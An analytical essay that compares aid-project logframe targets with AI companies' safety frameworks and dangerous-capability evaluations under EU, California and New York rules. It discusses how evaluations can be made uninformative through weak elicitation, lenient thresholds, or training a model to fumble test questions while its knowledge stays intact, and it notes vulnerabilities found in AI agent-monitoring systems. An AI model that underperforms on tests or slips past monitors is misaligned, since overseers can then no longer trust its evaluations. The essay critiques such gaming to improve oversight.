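# When audit and reporting requirements push AI evaluations toward safe but uninformative targets

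## Targets, audits and what a passed test can tell you

A donor that pays an environment agency to clean up a city's air can set a target such as "the agency has a working laboratory by the end of next year" or "the city has fewer days of severe air pollution". The agency can almost guarantee the laboratory, because it has the money, picks the contractor, and can pass the inspection even if the air gets no cleaner. It may work hard to reduce pollution and still fail, because pollution depends on factories, traffic, courts and the wind. But the donor learns much more from the pollution figures, since hearing that the laboratory has opened leaves it about as unsure as before whether the air is cleaner.

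An agency that must answer to auditors for its targets therefore has a reason to prefer the laboratory. Critics of development aid have argued since the 1980s that reporting requirements push whole programmes this way. The same concern now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and publish results, and the law increasingly requires them to. A company that writes its own test, sets its own passing mark and faces consequences for failing might come to favour tests it is sure to pass. The question here is whether that happens and what could prevent it.

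In this section, an *indicator* is what someone measures, such as days of severe pollution or a model's score on a test. A *target* is the value the indicator must reach, or stay below, for the result to count as a success. An *easy target* is one that the reporting organisation will almost certainly meet whether or not it achieves the underlying aim. An *informative target* is one whose result depends on whether the organisation achieves that aim, so it should change what a reader believes.

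### The logical framework

Aid donors usually write their targets into a planning matrix called the logical framework, or "logframe". Leon Rosenberg and others designed it in 1969–70 for USAID, the US government's aid agency, while working at the consulting firms Fry Associates and then Practical Concepts Incorporated (Gasper 2000, *Logical Frameworks*). USAID wanted evaluators, years later, to be able to compare what had happened in a project with what its planners had intended. From 1971, the agency required a summary matrix for every technical assistance project before final approval (MacArthur 1993, *The Logical Framework*).

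The original matrix has sixteen cells and fits on a sheet or two of paper. Its four rows are levels of objectives, each a means to the one above. Inputs are the project's money, staff and equipment, and outputs are what the project makes from them. The purpose is the benefit that should follow when people use the outputs, and the goal is the wider policy aim that the purpose serves. The columns give a description of each level, its indicators, their data sources, and the assumptions, which are conditions outside the project's control that must hold for one level to lead to the next.

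An invented version for the air-quality project might look like this. Each assumption stands one level below the result it helps to bring about.

| Level | Description | Indicator and target | Source of data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer people fall ill from dirty air | Hospital admissions for asthma fall 10% in five years | Hospital records | |
| Purpose | The city's air gets cleaner | Days of severe pollution fall from 60 a year to 30 | Street monitors | Other causes of asthma do not grow |
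| Outputs | A working laboratory and trained inspectors | Laboratory open by month 18; 40 inspectors certified | Handover certificate; training register | Courts fine the factories that inspectors report |
| Inputs | Funds, equipment, advisers | $4 million spent on schedule | Project accounts | Suppliers deliver on time |

The logframe's designers meant it as a remedy for targets of the laboratory kind. In MacArthur's example, an engineer could once consider the job done when the road was finished, but the logframe required the planner to explain what people would use the road for and what larger objective that use would serve. A completed logframe therefore contains informative targets as well as easy ones, at least on paper.

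However, managers have much more control over some rows than others. MacArthur reports that Canada's aid agency described the matrix as a series of hypotheses. The step from inputs to outputs is largely a management task. The step from outputs to purpose is more uncertain, and the step from purpose to goal probably depends more on outside influences than on the project itself. So the higher a target is in the table, the riskier it is for the manager and the more it interests the donor. The assumptions column also protects the manager. According to USAID's 1980 training material, it was meant to help "establish the practical limits of project responsibility". For example, if the air stays dirty because the courts refuse to fine the factories, the agency has still done everything it undertook to do.

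Other donors adopted the matrix over the next 25 years. Germany's technical cooperation agency began reworking it around 1980 into a procedure built on group workshops, and by the early 1990s the Norwegian and Danish agencies and the European Community had adopted versions of that procedure. Britain's aid ministry adopted the older USAID form in 1986, Sweden's agency followed in 1993, and the World Bank did so in the mid-1990s. The format itself hardly changed in thirty years. By 2000, Gasper found, nearly every aid funder used logframes and most made them compulsory, though he thought that users often filled in the boxes without much regard for the logic between them.

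### Safety frameworks, evaluations and system cards

AI developers' *safety frameworks* have a comparable structure. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

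OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability is a typical one. A model crosses it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a similar line for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. (Anthropic has since moved to a third version; METR's *Published company policies* lists number 3.1.)

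Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed a line of this sort, and no company will let novices try to build a weapon, so developers use stand-ins. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested how well it automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. In logframe terms, such a score is the indicator, and the target is the score below which the company concludes that the model is not dangerous. The assumption connecting them is that a low score reflects low ability.

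That assumption depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task on one attempt, with no tools, may succeed with twenty attempts, a code interpreter and further training on similar problems. Less effort produces a lower score, which makes a pass more likely where a low score counts as a pass. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

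Developers report the results of their safety evaluations in a *system card*, which they publish with the model. The word "audit" covers several kinds of work by outsiders. An external evaluator may test the model itself. A reviewer may assess the company's argument that its model is safe, as METR did in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A specialist may attack the safeguards. That same month, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks probing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor may also carry out a *compliance review*, which checks whether the company followed its own framework. If that framework requires little, a company can pass the review even though its model is dangerous.

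### Who must report what, as of December 2026

The EU imposes the heaviest duties. Its AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models and adds obligations for those whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025 to models put on the market on or after that date; older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, did not change these dates, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.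 Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk.

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model. That detail is in a code of practice, which companies may sign as a way to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a signatory must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Before release, it must give the AI Office a Model Report with all the relevant evaluation results, an account of how it elicited the model's abilities, at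 least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework is adequate.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, the code's appendices require evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers, for instance by giving the model more computing time, tools or extra training. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have already shown their model to be comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*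 (2025).

California's SB 53 imposes lighter requirements. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its main provisions apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework and explain how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds itself. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The statute also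 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

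The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not legally binding. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

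Both state laws enforce promises that the developer wrote, and New York explicitly lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework as a punishable violation. A developer that promises a demanding test therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with a vague or modest promise. The environment agency was in the same position. Other requirements partly offset this incentive. Both states require a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least makes a retreat visible. The European code covers whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the company kept to it. The code also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so every framework contains a threshold that some future model could cross, but the company decides how far beyond the current model to set it.

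### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives "informative" an exact meaning. Suppose that a model is either dangerous or safe and that it passes or fails a test. Write P(pass | dangerous) for the probability that a dangerous model passes. Then:

P(dangerous | pass) / P(safe | pass) = [P(dangerous) / P(safe)] × [P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | safe)]

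The odds that a model is dangerous after it passes a test equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the ratio of a dangerous model's chance of passing to a safe model's chance. If both are equally likely to pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more reassuring a pass is. An organisation is almost certain to meet an easy target whether its model is dangerous or safe, so the ratio is near 1.

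Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If safe models pass the company's test 98% of the time and dangerous ones 90%, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The new odds are about 0.23, which is a probability of 18.7%. The company can truthfully announce that its model passed, but the pass lowers the reader's estimate of the danger by only 1.3 percentage points.

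Suppose instead that safe models pass 80% of the time and dangerous ones 10%. The ratio is 0.125, so a pass lowers the odds of danger to about 0.03, a probability of 3%. This test is worse for the company because a fifth of safe models fail it, and each failure means delay, more testing or costly safeguards. Even a developer confident that its model is harmless would rather take the test with the 98% pass rate.

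Before anyone knows a test's result, we can summarise the test by how much the result will reduce the reader's uncertainty on average. This is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A reader who puts the probability of danger at p has an uncertainty of −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p), which is 0.722 bits at 20%. The lenient test leaves an average of 0.705 bits across passes and failures, so it yields about 0.017 bits. The stricter test leaves 0.468 and yields about 0.25, fifteen times as much.

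| Test | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 90% | 18.7% | 56% | 0.017 bits |
| Discriminating | 80% | 10% | 3.0% | 53% | 0.25 bits |
| Hair-trigger | 10% | 2% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 0.013 bits |

The lenient test still has some value, because a model that fails it is more likely than not to be dangerous, as the column for failures shows. But fewer than 4 in 100 models fail, so a reader will almost never see a failure.

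All these figures are invented. Real ones are hard to get, because an evaluator would need a supply of models already known to be dangerous to measure how often such models pass. The overall pass rate can't substitute for this measurement when dangerous models are rare, because nearly every model will then pass a good test as well as an easy one. Suppose 2% of models are dangerous, and 99% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones pass a test. The overall pass rate is 97%, slightly higher than the lenient test's 96%, yet a pass cuts the probability of danger from 2% to 0.1%. A long run of passes could therefore come from an easy test or from a good test of safe models, and an evaluator needs some evidence about how a dangerous model would have scored to tell which.

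### Two senses of "conservative"

People on both sides of an audit praise conservative targets, but they can mean opposite things by "conservative". A finance director's conservative sales target is one the firm is sure to meet, which makes it safe for whoever has to report against it. When a safety engineer sets a conservative load limit for a bridge, the limit is low enough to trigger a warning well before the load becomes dangerous. For an AI model, the finance director's approach would set the danger line so high that the model will certainly stay below it. The engineer's approach would set it low enough that models cross it while they are still probably harmless. The European code's safety margin is conservative in the engineer's sense.

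This kind of caution can also make a test less informative. The hair-trigger test in the table flags 98% of dangerous models but also 90% of safe ones. A warning therefore raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 21.4%, and the test yields about 0.013 bits of information on average, slightly less than the lenient one. The AI Act's computing threshold may be developing a similar problem. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that some 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the European Commission text, they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and that the threshold would then no longer pick out the most advanced ones.

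A test that flags almost every model as potentially dangerous can still be good policy. If strong safeguards are cheap and missing a danger would be catastrophic, a company may sensibly apply them to every model. The safeguards then protect the public, but nobody has learned from the test which models are actually dangerous.

### Goodhart's law and falsified results

Two better-known problems resemble easy targets but call for different remedies. One is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that an informative measure degrades once people pursue it for its own sake. The number of severe pollution days tracks air quality well enough until the agency's bonuses depend on it and the agency moves its monitors to the parks. Similarly, an AI developer might train a model on questions very like those in a biology test until it refuses or fumbles them, while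 its underlying knowledge stays intact. In terms of Bayes' rule, P(pass | dangerous) starts low and then rises. An easy target is a poor measure from the start, because its result never depended much on the underlying aim. The laboratory was already a poor guide to air quality when the donor agreed to it.

Falsification is simpler. The agency reports a laboratory that does not exist, or a developer publishes a score that its model did not get. The test may have been excellent, but the report misstates the result. An auditor can catch this by visiting the site or rerunning the evaluation. Fresh or secret test questions help against Goodhart's law. Neither audits nor such questions do much about an easy target, where the laboratory exists, the score is genuine, and an auditor would be right to confirm every figure. California's ban on false and misleading statements has the same limit. It covers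 a developer that invents a result. But a developer has probably broken no rule if it sets a threshold that no current model can reach, openly explains how it did so, and truthfully reports that its new model stayed below it.

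## The case that reporting requirements produce easy targets

Critics of aid reporting don't rest their case on laziness or fraud. They argue that sensible people at an environment agency and at its donor will settle on the laboratory as their target even if all of them want cleaner air. The argument has four premises:

1. The organisation that must report against a target helps to choose it.
2. Its money or standing depends on meeting the target.
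3. It loses more by missing a target than it gains by succeeding at a harder one.
4. After approval, the target stays fixed whatever anyone learns, or changes to match what the organisation achieved.

An organisation in this position does best to propose something it is sure to deliver.

### How the premises hold up in aid

Springfield Centre, a consultancy that works on aid programmes, complains in a blog post that contractors help to write the logframes on which their own payments depend. It compares this to asking students what the pass mark for an exam should be. Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015) describe a similar arrangement at the World Bank in *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*. Officials there told them that formal rules hardly constrain the choice of targets, which Bank teams negotiate with ministries project by project. The Bank's negotiators have their own reasons to prefer easy targets.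 Earlier research that Buch and colleagues cite suggests that the Bank rewards its staff mainly for getting loans approved and money paid out, while its internal reviewers look for targets that a project can feasibly meet.

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) attached consequences to targets through an annual review. Reviewers scored each programme's outputs from C to A++. A programme that scored badly had to take remedial measures, and DFID could close it, according to a 2018 report by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises UK aid.

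*The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010) makes the fullest case that failure is punished more than success is rewarded. Andrew Natsios, who had run USAID, writes that the agency faced stiff penalties for disobeying its overseers, but none if its staff stopped talking to local officials and business people about reform, which he considers central to the job. Herbert Beckington, USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, treated missed deadlines and unfinished projects as waste and mismanagement in his audits. Natsios thinks such delays are normal, because projects change course and overrun when local people help to design and run them. A project that finishes on time with perfect paperwork, he argues, has usually left those people out. He writes that staff focused even more on compliance after photographs appeared of investigators leading two senior officers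 away in handcuffs. Springfield Centre's post gives a milder example, in which a programme exceeded all its impact targets but lost marks for working with three partners instead of five.

The evidence on changes to targets after approval is more mixed. ICAI looked at 24 DFID programmes and found that teams frequently changed their logframe targets and did not always explain why. The teams said they were adapting to what they had learned. ICAI thought some might have been trying to improve the next year's score. Its representative Marcus Cox told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that one of the key weaknesses in DFID's controls was that it based scores purely on outputs while the targets kept changing.

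These targets had not started out easy, though. Staff told ICAI that a programme needed ambitious targets to win approval. DFID's guidance on scoring had also noted that many projects adopted "aspirational" targets, and it reminded staff to plan for results they expected the project to deliver. That is good advice for honest forecasting, but following it also means choosing targets that will probably be met. Oxfam's *Value for money in UK aid* raises the concern that teams promise a lot, secure the money, then lower their targets and call it adaptive management. If that happened, the targets became easy only after approval, and anyone who checked only the original plans would have missed the change.

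### Gasper's list of faults

Gasper used interviews and the aid agencies' own reviews to list the problems with logframes in practice. These problems have different causes, and only some of them support the critics' argument.

"Jamming" was USAID slang for squeezing too many steps into four rows. A planner who has to connect a training course to national prosperity in three steps leaves out most of the links between them. Gasper's example is a manpower-planning project in Jamaica whose goal was lower unemployment, measured by national statistics, which many forces stronger than the project affect. He would have tracked employment among the people the project dealt with and compared it with employment among similar people outside it. The project could do everything right and still miss the national target, so the target was not easy, but the donor could learn almost nothing about the project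 from it. Gasper thinks better training could fix much of this, so jamming is weak evidence about incentives.

The fault Gasper calls "lock-frame" fits the argument better. People filled in the logframe matrix, treated it as a contract and never updated it. Staff at Germany's technical cooperation agency avoided rethinking their plans because they feared seeming to admit error and because changes required new approvals and appraisal missions. A British official wrote in 1994 that the logframe had become a "desk exercise", usually completed at the last minute to secure funding. Gasper blames low trust. A funder that distrusts the recipient freezes objectives at every level, and is strictest about the lower ones because higher-level impact is hard to demonstrate.

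Gasper also complains that people confuse targets with indicators. An agency can count days of severe pollution without promising any particular number, and in 1973 USAID offered its planners a separate column for targets. Most discussion of logframes nevertheless treats the two as the same. Proposing to measure something then means committing to a figure, which gives a nervous agency a reason to measure less. Gasper contrasts this with a Japanese bank in the United States, where the American vice-presidents wanted targets. The Japanese president preferred to teach them a philosophy of banking and leave decisions to the people who knew the cases.

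Gasper uses "tunnel vision" to mean that an instruction to look at one thing becomes an instruction to look only at that thing. An organisation's capacity has many aspects, and a single number captures one at best. Harmful side effects tend to be missed entirely. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* argues that when gaming is possible, a hospital's meeting a target is compatible with four situations, only one of which is "all is well".

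Finally, indicators can become symbols of accountability. One real set of indicators recorded that 100 craftspeople had used 1,200 person-days of accounting courses and that craftspeople from 50 groups had received loans. These figures show that the money went where the project said it would, but not whether anyone now keeps better accounts. Gasper prefers another real indicator, that at least 60% of support activities should come from the craftspeople's own proposals. A donor would learn more from it about who was directing the project, although it still doesn't measure whether the craftspeople's businesses improved.

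Gasper also cites the researcher Bjørn Hersoug, who reported that some NGOs in developing countries kept several sets of goals on file, one for themselves and others for their various funders. Hersoug called this "double book-keeping". The practice complicates the critics' case, because an NGO could give its funder easy targets and still pursue demanding ones. The funder would learn little, but the NGO's work would not necessarily suffer. Gasper gives no figures for how often this or any of the other faults occurred.

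### Measurable programmes and auditable paperwork

Natsios argues that reporting pressure also affects which programmes donors fund. He considers it a principle of development that the most easily measured programmes are the least transformational, meaning the least likely to leave a country with institutions that work after the aid ends. An aid contractor can vaccinate children and count them, but helping a health ministry run its own vaccinations takes longer, depends on local politics and may fail.

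Budgets moved in the direction Natsios describes. Health grew from about 6% of US foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID staff considered scholarships for officials and people in civil society the agency's most successful kind of programme. USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s, but by 2010 it was awarding fewer than 1,000 a year. Natsios blames overseers who demanded outcome figures that scholarships could not produce quickly.

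Still, these numbers support Natsios's principle less well than they seem to. He notes that no lobby defends disease and that health programmes threaten fewer powerful people than court reform does. A fall in child mortality is also an informative target, and often a hard one, so a donor that moves money into health is not necessarily choosing the equivalent of the laboratory. He also cites a study of USAID's democracy programmes between 1985 and 2005 that found a measurable improvement in democracy, some of it years after the spending and so too late for an annual report. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that frequent reporting favours work with quick results.

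*The Audit Society*, by the accounting scholar Michael Power, helps to explain why auditors might not resist easy targets. Power argues that organisations under audit arrange their work to leave records an auditor can check, and that auditors then examine internal controls and paperwork more than the work itself. In the air-quality project, an auditor could confirm the laboratory's handover certificate in an afternoon. To judge whether the agency had cleaned the air, she would have to separate its influence from that of the weather and the economy, and someone would dispute her answer.

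The paperwork also takes time. In the late 1980s Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, asked colleagues who had just returned from the field how they had spent their weeks. She recalled, in an interview that Natsios quotes, that routine requirements had taken up almost all of their time. Her informal survey covered one bureau and can't show how much better the programmes would have been with fewer forms.

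### A model of the choice

Buch and colleagues use the argument to predict who will choose easy targets. They distinguish three kinds of target. A *form target* is met when a body or rule exists, such as a pollution laboratory or a new law. An *action target* is met when an agency does something, such as training a certain number of people. A *function target* is met when the intended result occurs, such as less water lost from pipes. They expect function targets to be the hardest to meet.

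In the model, a government compares the reward for meeting each target with the difficulty of meeting it. Country A depends on aid, so it benefits from its donor's approval whichever kind of target it meets. Country B has other sources of money, and its voters and investors reward it for clean air but give it almost nothing for a laboratory.

Invented numbers make the difference clear. Let p be the chance of meeting a target, R the reward for doing so and C the cost of the effort:

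net payoff = p × R − C

Suppose opening a laboratory has a 95% chance of success and takes 1 unit of effort, while meeting a clean-air target has a 50% chance and takes 3 units. Each country would gain 12 from meeting the clean-air target. Opening the laboratory is worth 10 to Country A and 1 to Country B.

| Country and target | Chance of success | Reward | Effort | Net payoff | Net payoff if failure also costs 6 |
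|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laboratory | 95% | 10 | 1 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| A: cleaner air | 50% | 12 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B: laboratory | 95% | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| B: cleaner air | 50% | 12 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

Country A chooses the laboratory even though it would gain as much from cleaner air as Country B. The donor could change Country A's choice by raising the reward for cleaner air from 12 to more than 23. Cutting the reward for the laboratory from 10 to about 4 would also work and be much cheaper.

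The last column shows the payoffs if the donor imposes a penalty of 6 for failure. The penalty takes only 0.3 off the laboratory's payoff, because the laboratory almost never fails, but it takes 3 off the payoff from cleaner air. Country B now only breaks even by trying to clean its air. If the penalty rose above about 6.8 and Country B had to pick one of the two, it would pick the laboratory as well.

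Country A's choice may be innocent, because a poor country may need a laboratory before it can do much about pollution. Buch and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation when they tested the model on World Bank projects.

### The ratchet effect

Organisations usually report year after year, which gives them another reason for caution. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed what happens when planners base the next target partly on the latest result, a practice he called almost universal in economic planning. A manager who beats this year's target earns more now but faces a harder one next year. Economists call the resulting temptation to hold back the *ratchet effect*.

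Suppose a manager's pay rises or falls by $100 for each unit above or below the target, and the planner moves the target halfway to the latest result every year. The manager usually meets a target of 100 exactly. One year the factory makes 101 units and the manager earns an extra $100. The next target is 100.5, so if output returns to 100, the manager loses $50. The manager loses $25 the year after, then $12.50, and the total losses approach $100. If the planner raises targets but never lowers them, the manager loses $50 every year and is worse off overall by the fourth year.

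The firm would have done better to make 100 units and keep quiet about its spare capacity. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, treat this as a problem of information. The firm knows more than the planner about what it can produce, and good results reveal some of that knowledge. Ambitious promises do the same, since an agency that volunteers a demanding target shows the donor what to ask for next time.

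It is less certain whether managers behave like this. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Year-end slacker or year-round performer?* (2018) describes the temptation to coast once a bonus is safe. But *The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, rejects the hypothesis for senior managers. Companies raised targets after good years, yet managers who had performed well tended to find their next target easier. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. *Target Ratcheting* likewise argues that rising targets alone are incomplete evidence of withheld effort. One reading is that companies deliberately leave good performers some slack, which would remove the reason to hold back by keeping targets comfortable.

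### Which premises hold for an AI developer

An AI developer has even more say over its targets than the environment agency. Under the state laws, it sets its own thresholds and has no donor to negotiate with. Under the European code, the AI Office plays part of the donor's role, but the company still writes the first draft.

What the developer loses by failing an evaluation is less clear. Companies can be fined for breaking their promises, but a company doesn't break a promise when its model crosses a threshold. It does have to pay for safeguards and may have to delay the release, which gives it an incentive to set thresholds high or put little effort into elicitation.

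Those costs probably exceed what a developer gains by passing a demanding test. A few months' delay could send customers to a rival, but few are likely to choose a model because its maker used a stricter biology test. This is a guess about buyers, and a serious accident could make them care more about testing.

The model of Countries A and B suggests that a developer's choice of test depends on its audience. If regulators, customers and journalists notice only that a model passed, a lenient test benefits the developer as much as a strict one, and it should choose the lenient one. If they can tell lenient tests from strict ones, a lenient pass is worth as little as the laboratory was to Country B. A developer also has a reason to want informative tests that an aid contractor may lack, since it could face lawsuits and lose business if its model helps someone build a weapon. But it can run those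 tests privately. Like Hersoug's NGOs, it could set demanding goals for its engineers and modest ones for the authorities, perhaps in a separate compliance document.

The premise about frozen targets applies poorly to AI. A laboratory does not become harder to open when the donor leaves the target unchanged, but AI models keep getting more capable, so a threshold far above this year's model may be within reach of the next one. A developer that locked its framework would find its tests harder to pass over time, and readers would learn more from a pass. The danger therefore lies in revisions, which the state laws require developers to disclose but which they can make without anyone's approval. Some revisions will be improvements, as researchers discover which tests measure anything useful. One lowered threshold is weak evidence of drift, but a long run of changes in the same direction would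 be much stronger evidence.

The ratchet effect is unlikely to lead a developer to make its models worse to keep future targets low, because it sells capability, but the developer might promise less. The European code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so a company that publishes an unusually thorough method may help define what the AI Office will expect of it next year. The AI Office would presumably expect the same of its competitors, which might make publishing more attractive to a company that is already ahead.

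## The case that imperfect targets are better than none

Defenders of the logframe concede much of what its critics say but disagree with them about what would replace it. The laboratory looks like a poor target compared with clean air, but a donor that dropped it might have no target at all, and a manager who had never written down what the project was for.

### What logframes replaced

Cracknell and Rednall studied the logframe in 1986 to advise Britain's aid ministry on whether to adopt it. According to Gasper, they saw three attractions. The first was that the matrix made planners put a project's objectives, which agencies had usually scattered across long documents, on a page that a busy senior official could take in. The second was that it was workable, because good principles of analysis seldom lasted unless an agency made them a compulsory routine, and the logframe, like cost-benefit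 analysis, came with fairly clear instructions. The third was that "something is better than nothing". Higher objectives were hard to define and measure, but existing practice was so poor that even a rough matrix would help.

They attached three conditions: users needed training, they had to understand the method's dangers, and the matrix had to shape a project from the start. Agencies often ignored the last condition, filling in the matrix after they had designed the project. Gasper concludes from USAID's own reviews that the early gains were only of the "something is better than nothing" sort. He thinks much the same of the German version, which many users credited with clearer objectives and more openness. Neither judgement includes the views of the aid's intended recipients, whom Cracknell and Rednall did not consult.

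Some of the benefits had little to do with whether the targets were informative. In the 1990s, social planners at the British ministry used the logframe to be heard in decisions that engineers and economists had dominated. The form had to include assumptions about how people would respond to a project, which gave anthropologists and gender specialists an official reason to question those assumptions.

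Gasper also reports an argument by Garner, a health researcher, that some modest targets deserve more credit. Suppose trials in one district have shown that giving women iodine reduces child deaths where iodine is scarce. A programme in the next district then needs to show only that women there received the iodine. Counting deaths would add little, because so many other things affect them. A target for pills delivered is as easy to audit as a target for opening a laboratory, but it is much more informative about the underlying aim because researchers have already tested the link between iodine and child deaths.

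*The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), a study for Sweden's aid agency, Sida, drew on a survey of 18 agencies, most of them NGOs and consultancies. It found that donors insisted on the logframe and NGOs put up with it, but that people on both sides commonly thought it "the best of a bad bunch". Greg Armstrong, a consultant who trains organisations in managing by results, reviewed the study in *SIDA's LFA Papers*. He agrees that rigid plans are undesirable, but thinks the greater risk is that agencies will spend public money without a clear idea of why, and that taxpayers will eventually lose faith in aid.

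Armstrong also disputes the study's claim that agencies rarely revise a logframe once a project is under way. He had seen at least four projects, each worth $5 million to $10 million, change their indicators midway, though four remembered cases don't show how often this happens. His experience also partly supports the critics, since he found that organisations forced to use the logframe rarely committed to it or kept it up.

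Buch and colleagues' model predicts that aid-dependent countries will choose the laboratory, but they deny that the push to measure results is "fundamentally misguided" and call better measurement overdue. In an initial search of the main donor countries' evaluations, they found that only Japan's aid agency had a programme for checking, after projects ended, what they had achieved. But they also argue that easy targets can crowd out harder reforms. If so, an imperfect target may displace something better.

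### How aid officials cope

In *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?*, Alexius and Vähämäki (2024) looked for "obsessive measurement disorder", a term Natsios coined for organisations so preoccupied with measurement that they lose touch with their mission. They conducted about 80 interviews with people at agencies, companies, NGOs and universities working on Swedish-funded aid. They found some worrying cases, but more often what they call pragmatic bureaucracy, in which officials follow the rules where possible and bend them where necessary.

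Many of the officials valued the demands made on them. A help-desk officer at Sida said that box-ticking questions prompted people to think about things they would otherwise have missed. A toxicologist at the Swedish Chemicals Agency recalled when the annual report was mostly a formality, and was glad that someone now read it and sent useful comments. He was less happy that a small budget item running more than 10% over could lead to "coaching calls" from Sida.

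People reacted differently to the same requirements, so the number of rules did not explain who found them obsessive. Alexius and Vähämäki conclude that how an organisation introduces and explains its controls matters more. Their book's *Appendix 2* lists conditions in which measurement is likely to do harm, including high staff turnover, many newcomers, too little time, and leaders who respond to outside criticism by adding more measurement. Inexperienced officials often play safe, and when Sida's management relaxed its reporting requirements, some of them added new ones of their own. One Sida officer insisted that a trade-union organisation use a particular results matrix, although the agency's director-general had made clear that partners did not have to.

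This is good evidence that sensible staff can stop measurement from damaging their work, but weaker evidence that donors learn much from the reports. Alexius and Vähämäki treat obsessive measurement as a subjective experience that nobody can verify objectively, and they did not compare the results of heavily and lightly measured projects. Some of the ways staff cope also give donors only a partial picture. One interviewee compared a project to a fruit salad. One donor wants to hear only about the bananas and another about the kiwis and oranges, so the organisation adjusts its reports and tries to keep the project the same. Like the NGOs with several sets of goals, it protects the project by telling each funder less.

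### A floor for AI developers

The argument for imperfect AI requirements is that even a developer that would otherwise publish nothing has to release a safety framework, so outsiders can compare its conduct with its promises. The least careful company also has to meet a minimum standard, and legislators can raise that standard once they see how companies respond.

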